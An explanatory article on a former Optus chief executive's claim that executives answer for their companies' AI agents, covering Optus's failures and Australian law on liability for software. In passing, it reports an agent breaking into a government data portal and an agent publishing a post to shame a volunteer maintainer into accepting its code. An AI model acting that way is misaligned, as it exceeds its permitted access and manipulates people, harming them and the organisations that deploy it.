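# Kelly Bayer Rosmarin's claim that executives are accountable for their companies' AI agents

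## What did Kelly Bayer Rosmarin say, and what did she mean by "accountable"?

On 27 October 2026, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, a former chief executive of the Australian telecommunications company Optus, told a conference in Sydney that a company's executives and board are accountable for the AI agents that act in its name. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with limited supervision, choosing and taking a series of actions with software tools. Companies have begun to give agents work that employees used to do, and some agents have strayed far from their assigned tasks. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. Such cases raise the question of who, if anyone, has to answer for what the software did.

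The conference was the AI Leadership Summit, which the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA) organises with the National AI Centre, a federal government body. CEDA describes itself as an independent public policy think tank. The economist Sir Douglas Copland founded it in 1960, and its members come from business, government, universities and community groups. According to CEDA, the National AI Centre used the 2025 summit to launch its current guidance for organisations that adopt AI, a set of six practices that replaced an earlier voluntary safety standard. In its listing for the 2026 event, *AI Leadership Summit 2026*, the National AI Centre gives the intended audience as executives and decision makers, so Bayer Rosmarin was speaking largely to the kind of people her claim concerned.

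The record of her remarks is *Former Optus CEO says execs responsible for bad AI agents* (2026), which Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, published the day after she spoke. There is no recording or summary from CEDA to compare it with. The report quotes her in fewer than a dozen sentences, and any reading of her position rests on those.

Bayer Rosmarin became chief executive of Optus in April 2020 and resigned in November 2023 after a large data breach and a network-wide outage, according to Insurance Journal's *Australian Telco Optus’ CEO Quits After Massive Network Outage and Cyber Attack* (2023). Since 15 December 2025 she has run Australian Unity, a member-owned health, wealth and care company, which announced her appointment in a statement (Australian Unity, 2025). She also co-founded and chairs Aigentsphere, which sells software for managing AI agents, according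 to *Our investment in Aigentsphere* (2026) by Main Sequence, its investor. She therefore gains if companies take her warning seriously.

Her host also had a tie to her employer. Melinda Cilento, CEDA's chief executive, was deputy chair of Australian Unity on the day of the speech. She was due to retire from that board at its annual meeting the next day, as Australian Unity (2026) had announced in August. The tie and the software business are both relevant context for Bayer Rosmarin's description of her own position as "very clear", though neither counts against the argument itself.

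### The argument

She said that executives and directors are accountable for the company and for "anyone – or thing – who acts in its name". She gave two kinds of case that she evidently expected her audience to accept already. Executives and directors answer for their people, including a person "five layers down in the organisation", and they answer for systems "if systems don't work". She then said "it's going to be true" that they are accountable for AI agents that make decisions in their name. Her general rule was that a company can outsource work or tasks, but "you can't outsource accountability".

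This argument extends familiar cases to a new one, and the familiar cases are well chosen. The chief executive of a company with thousands of staff has never met most of them and did not approve most of what they do, yet has to face the board and the customers when one of them causes serious harm. The chief executive also has to answer when a billing system, which has no intentions, overcharges people. An AI agent resembles both the employee and the billing system, because it is software that makes decisions a junior employee might otherwise have made. If distance from the act does not release the chief executive from accountability in the first case, and the lack of a human decision does not in the second, it is hard to see why the two together should.

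Another speaker at the summit, Rhys Weekley, chief technology and AI officer at Australia Post, described one way that agents differ from employees. He said that companies' access controls often rest on assumptions about what a person might realistically do. An employee may have permission to open thousands of files and never think to open them. An agent with the same permissions, running around the clock, is "going to go looking around for things", Weekley said, and might find them. Controls that work for people may therefore fail for agents, and executives may be less able to foresee what goes wrong. That is a good reason to be slower to call an executive careless, but a weaker reason to excuse the executive from answering for the agent's actions, because Bayer Rosmarin's version of accountability doesn't depend on foresight.

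Her phrase "in its name" leaves more room for dispute. It plainly covers an agent that a bank puts on its website to deal with customers. It less clearly covers an agent that an employee installs without permission, or one that abandons its task and does something nobody at the company wanted. She also refers first to people and things acting in the company's name ("its"), and a few sentences later to agents acting in "their" name, which could mean the company's or the executives'. The difference matters in law because a company is a separate legal person from the people who run it, and its duties do not automatically fall on them.

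Others had put the rule about outsourcing in a form that avoids this difficulty. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems at the University of Sydney, wrote about an AI assistant at the supermarket chain Woolworths that had rambled to customers about its mother. Gal (2026) argued that "accountability cannot be outsourced to an algorithm", and that a business that puts a system in front of the public "owns what that system says and does". Bayer Rosmarin's claim is stronger and needs more support, because it is about the people at the top of the business rather than the business itself.

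### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Many people know AI mainly as a chatbot that answers questions with text. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes a shift from models that produce content to agents that plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that an agent may take over the user's computer to complete its task.

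Suppose a customer tells a shop that a washing machine has not arrived. A chatbot can explain the refund policy and point the customer to the right form. An agent with the goal of resolving the complaint can look up the order, check the courier's tracking system, conclude that the machine is lost, refund $900 to the customer's card, order a replacement and email the new delivery date. Each step depends on the result of the one before, and nobody at the shop has to approve any of them.

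The two kinds of system also fail differently. If the chatbot misstates the refund policy, the harm comes when somebody relies on the answer, and there may be time to correct it. If the agent misreads the tracking data, the shop has already lost the $900. If it makes the same mistake on four hundred orders before anyone arrives in the morning, the shop has lost $360,000.

Chatbots and agents differ in degree. The same model can run either one, depending largely on the tools and permissions people give it. People at the shop decided that the software could issue refunds and whether to cap them. When Bayer Rosmarin spoke of agents "making decisions", she was describing systems that people had chosen to give the freedom to decide.

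### Accountability, blame and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean at least three different things. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences because of the position one holds, regardless of who acted. Blame is a judgment that a person did wrong and can fairly be criticised for it. Liability is exposure to a legal consequence, such as damages, a penalty or a ban from managing companies. People easily confuse the three because they can all fall on one person.

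They can also apply to different people. For example, a clerk three months into a job at a building firm gets an email, apparently from a supplier, with new bank details. The clerk pays a $300,000 invoice into the new account, which belongs to a fraudster. The firm's rule is that staff must telephone a supplier before they change its bank details. The clerk's manager knows the rule but has told the team to skip the calls until the end of the quarter because they are behind.

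The clerk made the payment, but most people would blame the manager, who switched off the check and left a newcomer exposed. The firm is legally liable for the $300,000 it still owes the supplier. The chief executive had never heard of the clerk or the manager's instruction, but still has to tell the board how the money was lost, make sure the calls start again and perhaps give up a bonus. That duty is part of the job, even if nobody thinks the chief executive did anything wrong.

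If an auditor had twice warned the chief executive that staff were skipping the calls, and the chief executive had let it continue, the chief executive would also be to blame and might be personally liable. The chief executive is accountable in either case, but blame and liability depend on what he or she knew and did.

If an AI agent takes the clerk's place, the firm still owes the money and the chief executive still has to explain the loss. Blame becomes harder to assign, because the agent can't properly be blamed, and those who might be now include whoever let the agent change bank details, the manager who removed the check and the company that built the agent. Liability depends on which law applies. The Australian law firm Mallesons names consumer protection, contract, privacy and negligence, particularly where agents deal directly with customers, enter transactions or handle personal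 information.

Bayer Rosmarin's examples make sense only if accountability is a duty to answer that comes with the position, whether or not the executive is at fault. No chief executive can be at fault for everything that somebody five layers down does, and a system can break without anyone having done wrong.

She was less definite about what the duty involves. In the quoted remarks she did not say to whom executives must answer or what they should lose when an agent does harm. She grouped the executive team with the board, although most boards include non-executive directors, who oversee management but do not run the business and may know very little about any particular agent. She also used "accountable" for people lower down the organisation, saying that each agent should have an "accountable human owner". By her own rule, executives who appoint such an owner hand over the work of watching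 the agent but must still answer for it.

### The change of headline

Information Age first published its report as *Former Optus CEO says execs are liable for bad AI agents* (2026), then changed "are liable" to "responsible". Bayer Rosmarin used neither word in her quotations, which are the same in both versions. She said "accountable" five times in three sentences, and then "accountability". The editors also removed a clause that had linked the 2023 Optus outage to several deaths, which suggests that they were correcting the article for accuracy and not just polishing it.

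By using the word "liable", the headline changed a statement about the duties of office into one about law. A director who saw only the headline could have concluded that a court would make executives pay whenever an agent misbehaved, and a customer who had lost money to an agent might have thought the chief executive was the person to sue. Bayer Rosmarin made neither claim in the words the magazine quoted. Executives may be liable in some circumstances, but that depends on statutes and court decisions, and she cited none.

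"Responsible" is safer because it is vaguer. It could mean that executives must answer for agents, are at fault for what agents do, or will have to pay, and the headline doesn't make clear which. Both headlines also limit the claim to "bad" agents, but Bayer Rosmarin spoke of any agent that acts in the company's name, including one that harms somebody while doing exactly what its owners asked.

A smaller shift in wording remains in both versions. According to the report's opening sentence, she said that executives "must be held accountable", but in the quotations she said that they "are accountable". An executive can have a duty to answer even if nobody has the power to demand an answer. Bayer Rosmarin asserted that the duty exists, but the quotations don't address whether anybody enforces it.

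### Agreement from Telstra

Dayle Stevens, the AI chief at Optus's larger rival Telstra, said something similar at the same summit. "Someone is always accountable" for the decisions of AI systems, she said, and "we can never blame the AI" for having made one. A familiar way of blaming the AI is to attribute a failure to the system's "autonomous nature". An article on AIhub argues that this excuse confuses two meanings of "autonomous". In software, the word means the capacity to act without step-by-step direction, while in Kantian moral philosophy it means a rational being's capacity to act on principles it has reflectively endorsed, which no current AI system has. The article warns that confusing the two draws scrutiny away from the human decisions behind every training run, permission and deployment.

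Stevens added that a decision, right or wrong, "has to be explainable", a condition missing from Bayer Rosmarin's quoted remarks. If accountability includes a duty to explain, it depends partly on engineering. If the shop in the washing machine example had kept no record of what its agent looked up and why it issued each refund, the chief executive could apologise for the $360,000 and repay anyone who lost money, but could not say what had happened.

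Her "always" is better read as a rule for companies to follow than as a description of what happens. Undark's opinion piece *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes what happened to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the programming library Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post on its own blog that presented a routine technical decision as prejudice, in an attempt to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code. The person behind the agent later made contact, but anonymously. Stevens would say that this person was accountable, but Shambaugh didn't know who it was. Bayer Rosmarin's version is more useful here, at least when a company deployed the agent, because the names of a company's directors are on the public record.

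## Who answered for the failures at Optus?

Bayer Rosmarin spoke from experience when she said that executives are accountable "if systems don't work". During her time at Optus, the company had a data breach in September 2022 and a major network outage in November 2023. A second major outage followed in September 2025 under her successor, Stephen Rue. The faults lay in web code, routers and a firewall upgrade, not in AI agents.

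### The 2022 data breach

Between 17 and 20 September 2022, an intruder accessed Optus's customer records. The records contained names, birth dates, home addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses, passport numbers and driving licences, according to Croft (2024). The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which enforces privacy law, says the breach affected about 9.5 million people. Some of their information later appeared on the dark web, a part of the internet that conceals who is using it.

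The detailed account of the cause is still an allegation. It comes from a lawsuit in which ACMA, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, accuses Optus Mobile of failing to protect the confidentiality of customers' information. TechRepublic's *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* describes the alleged sequence. Optus had designed an API, an interface through which one computer system requests data from another, to let customers access information through a subdomain of its website. In 2018 a coding error disabled the API's access controls. The API was not in use, but in 2020 it became reachable from the internet. In August 2021 Optus found and fixed the same error on its main website but missed it on the subdomain.

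iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* recalls that earlier accounts described an API with no check on who was asking for data. ACMA instead alleges that Optus had controls and that a coding error let people bypass them. Cyber Daily's *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack* (2024) quotes the regulator's allegation that Optus failed to detect the error for four years before the breach. A faulty control is harder for senior managers to notice than a missing one, because the faulty one would still appear on a list of the company's safeguards.

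The coding error came two years before Bayer Rosmarin became chief executive, but the incomplete repair happened while she held the job. ACMA's allegation that the company did not detect the error does not imply that she knew about it. By her own standard of accountability, she still had to answer for the breach, including the part that began before her tenure.

Neither regulator has sued Bayer Rosmarin. ACMA filed its case against Optus Mobile in May 2024, and in its public statement it describes the matter as before the court and announces no outcome. The privacy regulator sued two other Optus companies in August 2025, alleging that they failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from October 2019 onwards. According to The New Daily (2025), the regulator alleges one contravention for each person affected, and the maximum penalty for each contravention is A$2.22 million.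 The theoretical maximum is about A$21 trillion, roughly 200 times the market value of Optus's Singaporean owner, Singtel, so it is no guide to the likely penalty. The privacy case was still running in June 2026, when the judge allowed people suing Optus in a class action to intervene (Maguire, 2026, *Optus data-breach class allowed to intervene in Australian watchdog's case*).

### The November 2023 outage

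At about 4.05 am on 8 November 2023, Optus's internet, mobile and landline services failed across Australia. *The Optus network outage*, a report by an Australian Senate committee, sets out the evidence on the cause. Singtel was carrying out a scheduled software upgrade on the international exchange through which Optus connects to other networks. The upgrade took one link out of service, so information about where to send internet traffic reached Optus through another link with a different configuration. The resulting changes spread through the layers of Optus's network and exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 routers.

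Each router then disconnected itself from the core of the network. Optus had spare routers in case some failed, but they had the same safety limit and disconnected too. Staff had to restart about 100 devices at 14 locations, and Optus did not declare the outage over until 4 pm. An estimated 10.2 million subscribers and 400,000 small businesses lost service.

A separate problem stopped many people from reaching Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number. A phone whose own network is down is supposed to place emergency calls through another company's network. A government review found that Optus's 4G and 5G towers had switched themselves off, but some 3G towers stayed on without being able to carry calls. Phones within range of those 3G towers apparently did not look for another network. Optus had told customers in its first public statement, at 6.33 that morning, that they could still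 call 000, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

Optus was slow to establish how many emergency calls had failed. It told the Senate committee on 17 November that the number was 228, and that it had checked on every caller and found them all "okay". It then changed this to 229. In January 2024 it said that at least 2,697 calls had failed, and that its earlier count was wrong because somebody had searched a company system with the wrong setting. ACMA later found that 2,145 people had been unable to reach the emergency service and that Optus had failed to make 369 of the required welfare checks.

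Optus also changed its explanation for the outage. It first cited a "technical network fault". On 13 November it described routing changes that followed a software upgrade and overwhelmed key routers. Two days later a spokesperson reportedly said that Singtel's exchange was responsible. Singtel replied that its upgrade "was not the root cause", and on 17 November Optus told the committee that the upgrade had only triggered the outage and that the root cause was the configuration of its own routers. The Kyabram Free Press reported that Optus, in its updated submission, attributed the shutdown to the routers' default settings.

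Bayer Rosmarin told the senators that Singtel's statement was "not a contradiction but rather a clarification". That was partly fair, because Optus's statement of 13 November had mentioned the routers' safety limits. But it had not made clear that the main fault was in Optus's own network, the most important fact for deciding who should answer for the outage.

### The Senate hearing and the resignation

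Bayer Rosmarin appeared before the committee on 17 November with Lambo Kanagaratnam, who ran Optus's networks. She apologised: "We let you down, and for that I am deeply sorry." She accepted that the network "should have coped" with the routing change. She said that Optus had reviewed its risks in detail but that its team had not known about the safety mechanism that shut the routers down. Cisco, which made the routers, said they had "performed as configured".

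She was more guarded about the emergency calls. According to the Parliament of Australia report, she said Optus took accountability for its role but that it was too soon to say what had caused the calls to fail. On fines, she accepted that Optus was responsible for the outage but said it was too early to determine who was at fault for the lost calls, and she asked for an investigation.

It was reasonable to wait for the facts before saying whether the company should pay a fine, because the cause of the failed calls was still unknown at the time of the hearing. Waiting may look like a retreat from her 2026 rule, which does not depend on fault, but a fine is a question of liability. Optus gave its explanation about the 3G towers two months later, and outside experts advising the government's review supported it.

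Her defence of Optus's communications was less successful. She phoned the communications minister at 8.32 am and gave her first interview at about 10.40 am, more than six hours into the outage. She said she had put the crisis response first and had little information to share, but acknowledged that "there is always more we could have done". In September 2024, the committee found the company's public communications "manifestly inadequate", according to Critical Comms' *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*.

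Customers bore much of the cost. Optus calculated that a refund for the lost day would be only A$1 or A$2 each, and it offered extra data or faster home internet instead. By the time of the hearing, about 8,500 customers and small businesses had contacted it about compensation. It was discussing claims worth A$430,000 and had paid A$36,000. Bayer Rosmarin argued that there was no precedent for telecommunications companies covering business losses from outages, and that setting one would affect other essential services too.

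Bayer Rosmarin announced her resignation on 20 November. In a statement released by Singtel and quoted by Fortune (2023), she said that after "personal reflection" she had decided leaving was in Optus's best interest. Singtel credited her with better financial results and a larger market share. The Weekly SOURCE's *Former Optus CEO appointed head of Australian Unity* (2025) later said she lost the job because of the outage. Neither account establishes whether the directors of Optus or Singtel asked her to go.

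A quick resignation can also get in the way of the duty to explain. After she left, Michael Venter, the finance chief who temporarily replaced her, finished explaining what had gone wrong, writing to the committee in January 2024 to correct the number of failed calls.

Optus subsidiaries paid a penalty of more than A$12 million a year after the outage, according to ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024). The regulator found the company itself at fault, saying that Optus had failed in several areas of managing its network and that the outage "should have been preventable".

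### The September 2025 outage and the deaths

Information Age was right to remove the clause that tied deaths to the 2023 outage. Official sources link deaths to the 2025 outage, almost two years after Bayer Rosmarin left. James Chisholm, deputy secretary for communications in the responsible federal department, told senators in his *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that the failure of 18 September 2025 "was linked to 3 deaths". The terms of reference for a later Senate inquiry, in Parliament of Australia's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025), also connect the deaths with that outage. Neither the Senate committee's chapters on the 2023 outage and its causes nor ACMA's announcement of the penalty mentions any deaths.

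The magazine's mistake may have come from a mixed-up link. The corrected Information Age article still attributes the 2023 outage to "human error" and links those words to a 2025 story about a "deadly outage".

Early reports linked four deaths to the 2025 outage, but Optus said in December 2025 that police had told it only two were connected, as Information Age reported. The outage lasted almost 14 hours and began when Optus and its contractor Nokia botched a firewall upgrade. People made more than 600 emergency calls through the affected part of the network, and about three quarters of them failed. Some phones switched to another company's network, but Kerry Schott, who led an independent review for Optus, found that this could take 40 to 60 seconds. She thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long in silence.

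In July 2026 ACMA sued Optus Mobile over the outage. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached its emergency call obligations on 1,005 occasions, each with a maximum penalty of A$250,000, for a theoretical total of just over A$251 million. The regulator said it sued partly because another major failure had happened so soon after the one in 2023.

The consequences for individuals are much less clear. Rue resisted calls to resign. When Optus published the Schott review in December 2025, its chairman, John Arthur, said the board would take action over "individual accountabilities", and that this would range from financial penalties to dismissal. He did not name the people or teams. Scott Perkins, who later became chair, also said employees responsible for the outage could face financial penalties and disciplinary action, according to Information Age (2026).

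The finance chief, Venter, and the chief information officer, Mark Potter, both announced they were leaving. Optus called Venter's departure a planned retirement and did not link either exit to the outage, according to SBS's *Optus executives step down as triple-zero disaster fallout continues* (2025). It would be unfair to count either departure as a punishment.

The Communication Workers Union objected to the threat of dismissal. Optus's leaders had told the Senate inquiry that staff failed to pass information about the seriousness of the outage up the company. James Perkins, the union's national assistant secretary, argued that "those at the top" should be accountable and that Optus should not shift the blame to its employees. The two positions are partly compatible, because an employee who ignored a clear procedure may deserve some blame while the chief executive still has to explain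 why the company depended on that employee to raise the alarm. The Schott review found gaps in Optus's processes for accountability and escalation, according to RNZ (2025), which suggests that the problem went beyond a few individuals.

### Who bore the consequences

The table lists the known consequences of each failure. A dash means that no publicly known consequence is identified here, though companies may have made private decisions about pay or discipline.

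| Episode | Company | Chief executive | Other executives | Board | Staff involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 data breach | Two regulators' lawsuits and a class action | Bayer Rosmarin stayed for 14 months | — | — | — |
| November 2023 outage | Penalties of more than A$12 million; compensation and extra data for customers | Bayer Rosmarin apologised, faced a Senate hearing and resigned | The head of networks faced the same hearing | — | — |
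| September 2025 outage | Lawsuit with a theoretical maximum of about A$251 million | Rue faced a Senate inquiry and kept his job | Two left, but Optus did not link their exits to the outage | The chairman faced the Senate inquiry | Possible penalties or dismissal for unnamed people, who may include executives |

The regulators brought all of these cases against companies. The same is true of a separate case over Optus's sales practices, in which the Federal Court ordered Optus Mobile to pay A$100 million in September 2025. According to the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator, the company had admitted unconscionable conduct in selling phones and contracts and in the debt collection that followed. Paterson (2025) explains in *A $100 million fine for ‘appalling’ predatory sales practices* that more than 400 people were pressured or misled over several years up to 2023. Bayer Rosmarin may have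 been chief executive for part of that period, but the company had to pay the penalty.

No individual is a defendant in any of the regulators' cases described here. The cases do not show that every executive acted properly, because an officer's personal liability depends on a separate legal test that these cases do not apply. Bayer Rosmarin's resignation does not show that she broke the law or was personally to blame for the routers.

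She was held accountable because of the office she held. She had to apologise, explain the failure in public and, by her own account, leave for the good of the company. The loss was real, but it did not end her career. Two years later Australian Unity appointed her on a salary of A$1.5 million plus bonuses.

These consequences did not match the seriousness of the harm. Bayer Rosmarin lost her position after an outage that official sources do not link to any deaths, while Rue kept his after one that they do link to deaths. This may be because the 2023 outage was the second national crisis of her tenure, whereas Rue had taken over only in 2024 and said that he had already begun to reform the company. But no public rule governed either outcome.

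Outsiders can also do little to check whether executives were penalised in other ways. The University of Sydney (2025), in an article on the 2025 outage, points out that without information about executives' pay, the public cannot tell whether it rewards them for keeping people safe. Optus's board promised financial penalties for individuals, but it did not say who would pay them or how much.

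## When does the law treat an AI agent's act as the company's own?

In the Optus cases, regulators sued companies over faulty code and a botched upgrade, and nobody had to ask whom the software had acted for. That question arises with AI agents because they do work that employees used to do. Courts have special rules for employees and others who act in a company's name, but those rules don't fit software. A company will probably still be liable for much of the harm its AI agents cause, but the injured person will sometimes have to prove more than if an employee had made the same mistake.

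This section covers the company's civil liability, meaning compensation, the enforcement of contracts and civil penalties. Criminal liability and the personal liability of officers depend on other tests.

### How people make a company liable

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. Suppose a builder tells its purchasing manager to buy up to $50,000 of timber at a time. The manager has actual authority to commit the builder to contracts within that limit. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If the builder has paid for the manager's larger orders for years, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can probably hold the builder to an order for $80,000. Mallesons points out that a principal is generally not liable for an agent who acts outside both kinds of authority.

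Under vicarious liability, employers are also liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The High Court of Australia restated the test in November 2024 in *Bird v DP*, a case about sexual abuse by a Catholic priest. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Bird v DP (a pseudonym) [2024] HCA 41* (2024), a court must ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee and whether the act took place in the course or scope of the employment. For example, if a courier runs a red light on the way to a customer and hits a cyclist, the employer is liable. The employer generally isn't liable if the courier had borrowed the van for a weekend trip, because the courier was then "on a frolic of their own", in the traditional phrase.

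The priest in *Bird* was neither an employee nor an agent of the diocese. Lower courts had held the diocese vicariously liable because the relationship was "akin to employment", but the High Court refused to extend the rule to such relationships and left any such change to parliament. An injured person who argued that an AI agent was much like an employee would face the same obstacle.

### Why an AI agent fits neither rule

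Agency is a relationship between two legal persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a liability that an employee has incurred, but an AI agent is not an employee and, more fundamentally, software cannot incur liability.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached the same view in July 2026. It concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, although an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier ones, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

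A company would have a weak defence if it used this gap to argue that the agent was not its employee, had no authority to do what it did, and had gone off on a frolic. The frolic rule separates the company from another person who did the wrong, and with an AI agent there is no other person. The Governance Institute of Australia's *AI agents* predicts that Australian courts will treat a company's agents as part of its IT systems, so that the company may find it harder to disown an agent than a rogue employee. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises directors that organisations will generally be liable for their AI systems, even when nobody explicitly told the system to act.

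These are lawyers' predictions. In early 2026, Mallesons knew of no Australian case on liability for an AI agent, and its *Governance in the Age of Agentic AI*, from around May, still described the question as "yet to be tested in Australia".

Treating the agent as equipment can also leave an injured person without compensation. Suppose a maintenance coordinator at a shopping centre carelessly misreads an inspection log and puts a faulty lift back into service, and a shopper breaks a leg. The centre is vicariously liable, however well it trained and supervised the coordinator. If an AI agent misreads the log instead, there is no careless employee. The shopper has to show that the centre itself was careless, perhaps because it let the agent approve lifts without a human check or never tested it. A centre that had taken sensible precautions might owe the shopper nothing.

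A non-delegable duty can close this gap in some settings. An organisation with such a duty must ensure that care is taken, even after it hands the work to somebody else. The UK taskforce's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI even if it was not negligent in using the AI.

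Australia's High Court interpreted these duties broadly in February 2026, in another case about a priest's abuse of a child. According to K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026), the court held that a diocese could breach its duty through a delegate's intentional wrong, even if the delegate was not an employee. The delegate was a person, so an Australian court would still have to decide whether the same reasoning covers software.

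Some scholars would close the gap by making AI systems legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, she writes, but each has acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced under the law. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. Personhood could even help a company by letting it blame a separate defendant that has no money.

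### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's liability for its software is a Canadian one over less than C$1,000, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the lower rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept claims after travel.

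Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and the airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this as suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the airline's argument would also have excused it from liability for information from its human staff.

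Rivers rejected the argument in a few sentences, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Moffatt also had to show carelessness, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why customers should trust the linked page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. It also relied on terms in its conditions of carriage but did not produce them. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

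The ruling has very little force as a precedent. It does not bind courts in Canada, let alone in Australia, although an Australian judge could find its reasoning persuasive. The tribunal hears small claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners. Rivers decided the case from documents, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Rivers also seems to have made arithmetic mistakes, since the fares and charges he lists produce damages of C$670.88.

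It also offers little guidance on AI agents. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it may not have used AI at all. A chatbot that misstates a refund policy is easy to see as part of a website, but an agent that leaves its assigned task and alters another company's records would be a harder case.

### Contracts that no human had read

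*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, concerned software that made trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with software that set its own prices. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected market prices from other exchanges. Orders on its exchange dwindled. B2C2's software was designed to use a fallback price when there were too few orders, and it offered to sell one unit of ether for 10 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate.

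Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

The court held that the trades were contracts even though no human knew beforehand that they would happen or on what terms. Both sides had chosen to deal through software and to accept what it did within its programmed limits.

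Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake that B2C2 should not be allowed to exploit. That argument depended on what B2C2 knew, but nobody at the company knew about the trades when they took place. The court therefore considered what the person who wrote the software knew, both when he wrote it and up to the moment of the contract. It included the later period because a trader might learn of the other side's error and leave the program running to profit from it. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who designed almost all of the software, had set the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and protect the company, not to exploit anyone's error, so the contracts stood.

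The majority of four included a former Chief Justice of Australia, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020), so the majority's view may have more influence in Australia. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought any human who had seen the trades would have realised something had gone badly wrong, and that the law should take this into account.

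The majority's reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it made sense to ask what its programmer had intended. An AI agent can respond to conditions that nobody planned for, and the engineers who trained its model will usually know nothing about the contract. A court could instead consider what the staff who set the agent's goal and spending limit knew, since the majority also referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". But if only human knowledge counts, a company could keep the profit if its agent exploited another company's pricing error before any human knew about it. Two legal scholars quoted in the judgment, Low and Mik, warned that a test of actual knowledge at the time of the contract would let anyone who traded by algorithm escape the rules on mistake, which "cannot be correct".

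### Four routes in Australian law

The Australian Consumer Law prohibits businesses from misleading or deceiving people in trade. A company can break this rule even if it was honest and careful, so a customer does not have to prove fault. In Australia, Moffatt would not have needed to show that the airline was careless with its chatbot.

Mallesons describes one way agents may mislead people, known as context rot. As an agent uses more tools and gathers more information, some of it irrelevant, it gets worse at recalling facts and reasoning about them. After dozens of searches, the shop's agent in the washing machine example might give a customer the delivery date for somebody else's order. If the customer took an unpaid day off work to wait for the machine, the shop could not defend itself by proving that it had tested the agent well.

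**Contract.** A company can be bound by a contract, or break one, without being at fault, though some contracts promise only reasonable care. If an agent orders 4,000 chairs instead of 400 and the order looks genuine, the supplier can probably enforce it. The company gave the agent the means to place orders, and it can't rely on its private intention to buy fewer chairs.

The law offers some protection against people who take advantage of an obvious error. The Singapore judges discussed *Taylor v Johnson*, in which the Australian High Court held that a court could set aside a contract because one side believed the other was seriously mistaken about the price or value of what it was selling. Somebody who talks a car dealer's AI agent into selling a new car for $1 would therefore have trouble enforcing the sale.

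In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove fault. Mallesons expects courts to consider what the company did to reduce the risk and how much human oversight it kept. It adds that replacing a person with an agent without proper testing and safeguards may itself be negligent. The shopper with the broken leg would therefore want the centre's test results, its records of earlier errors and the name of whoever decided that the agent could approve lifts on its own.

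The claimant must also show that the carelessness caused the harm, which may be difficult if nobody can explain why the agent acted as it did. The UK taskforce accepts this difficulty but thinks English courts can handle it. If several companies were careless and each contributed to a single injury, the claimant may only need to show that a company's carelessness "materially contributed to the damage".

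In privacy law, whether fault matters depends on the rule. Companies must take reasonable steps to protect personal information, so a regulator must show that a company's precautions fell short, as the privacy regulator alleges against Optus. A company can break the stricter limits on using and disclosing information without being careless, for example by deliberately giving an agent its customers' medical details for a purpose the law does not allow. Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless. Intent or recklessness may be very hard to prove if an agent published the information and no human at the company expected it to.

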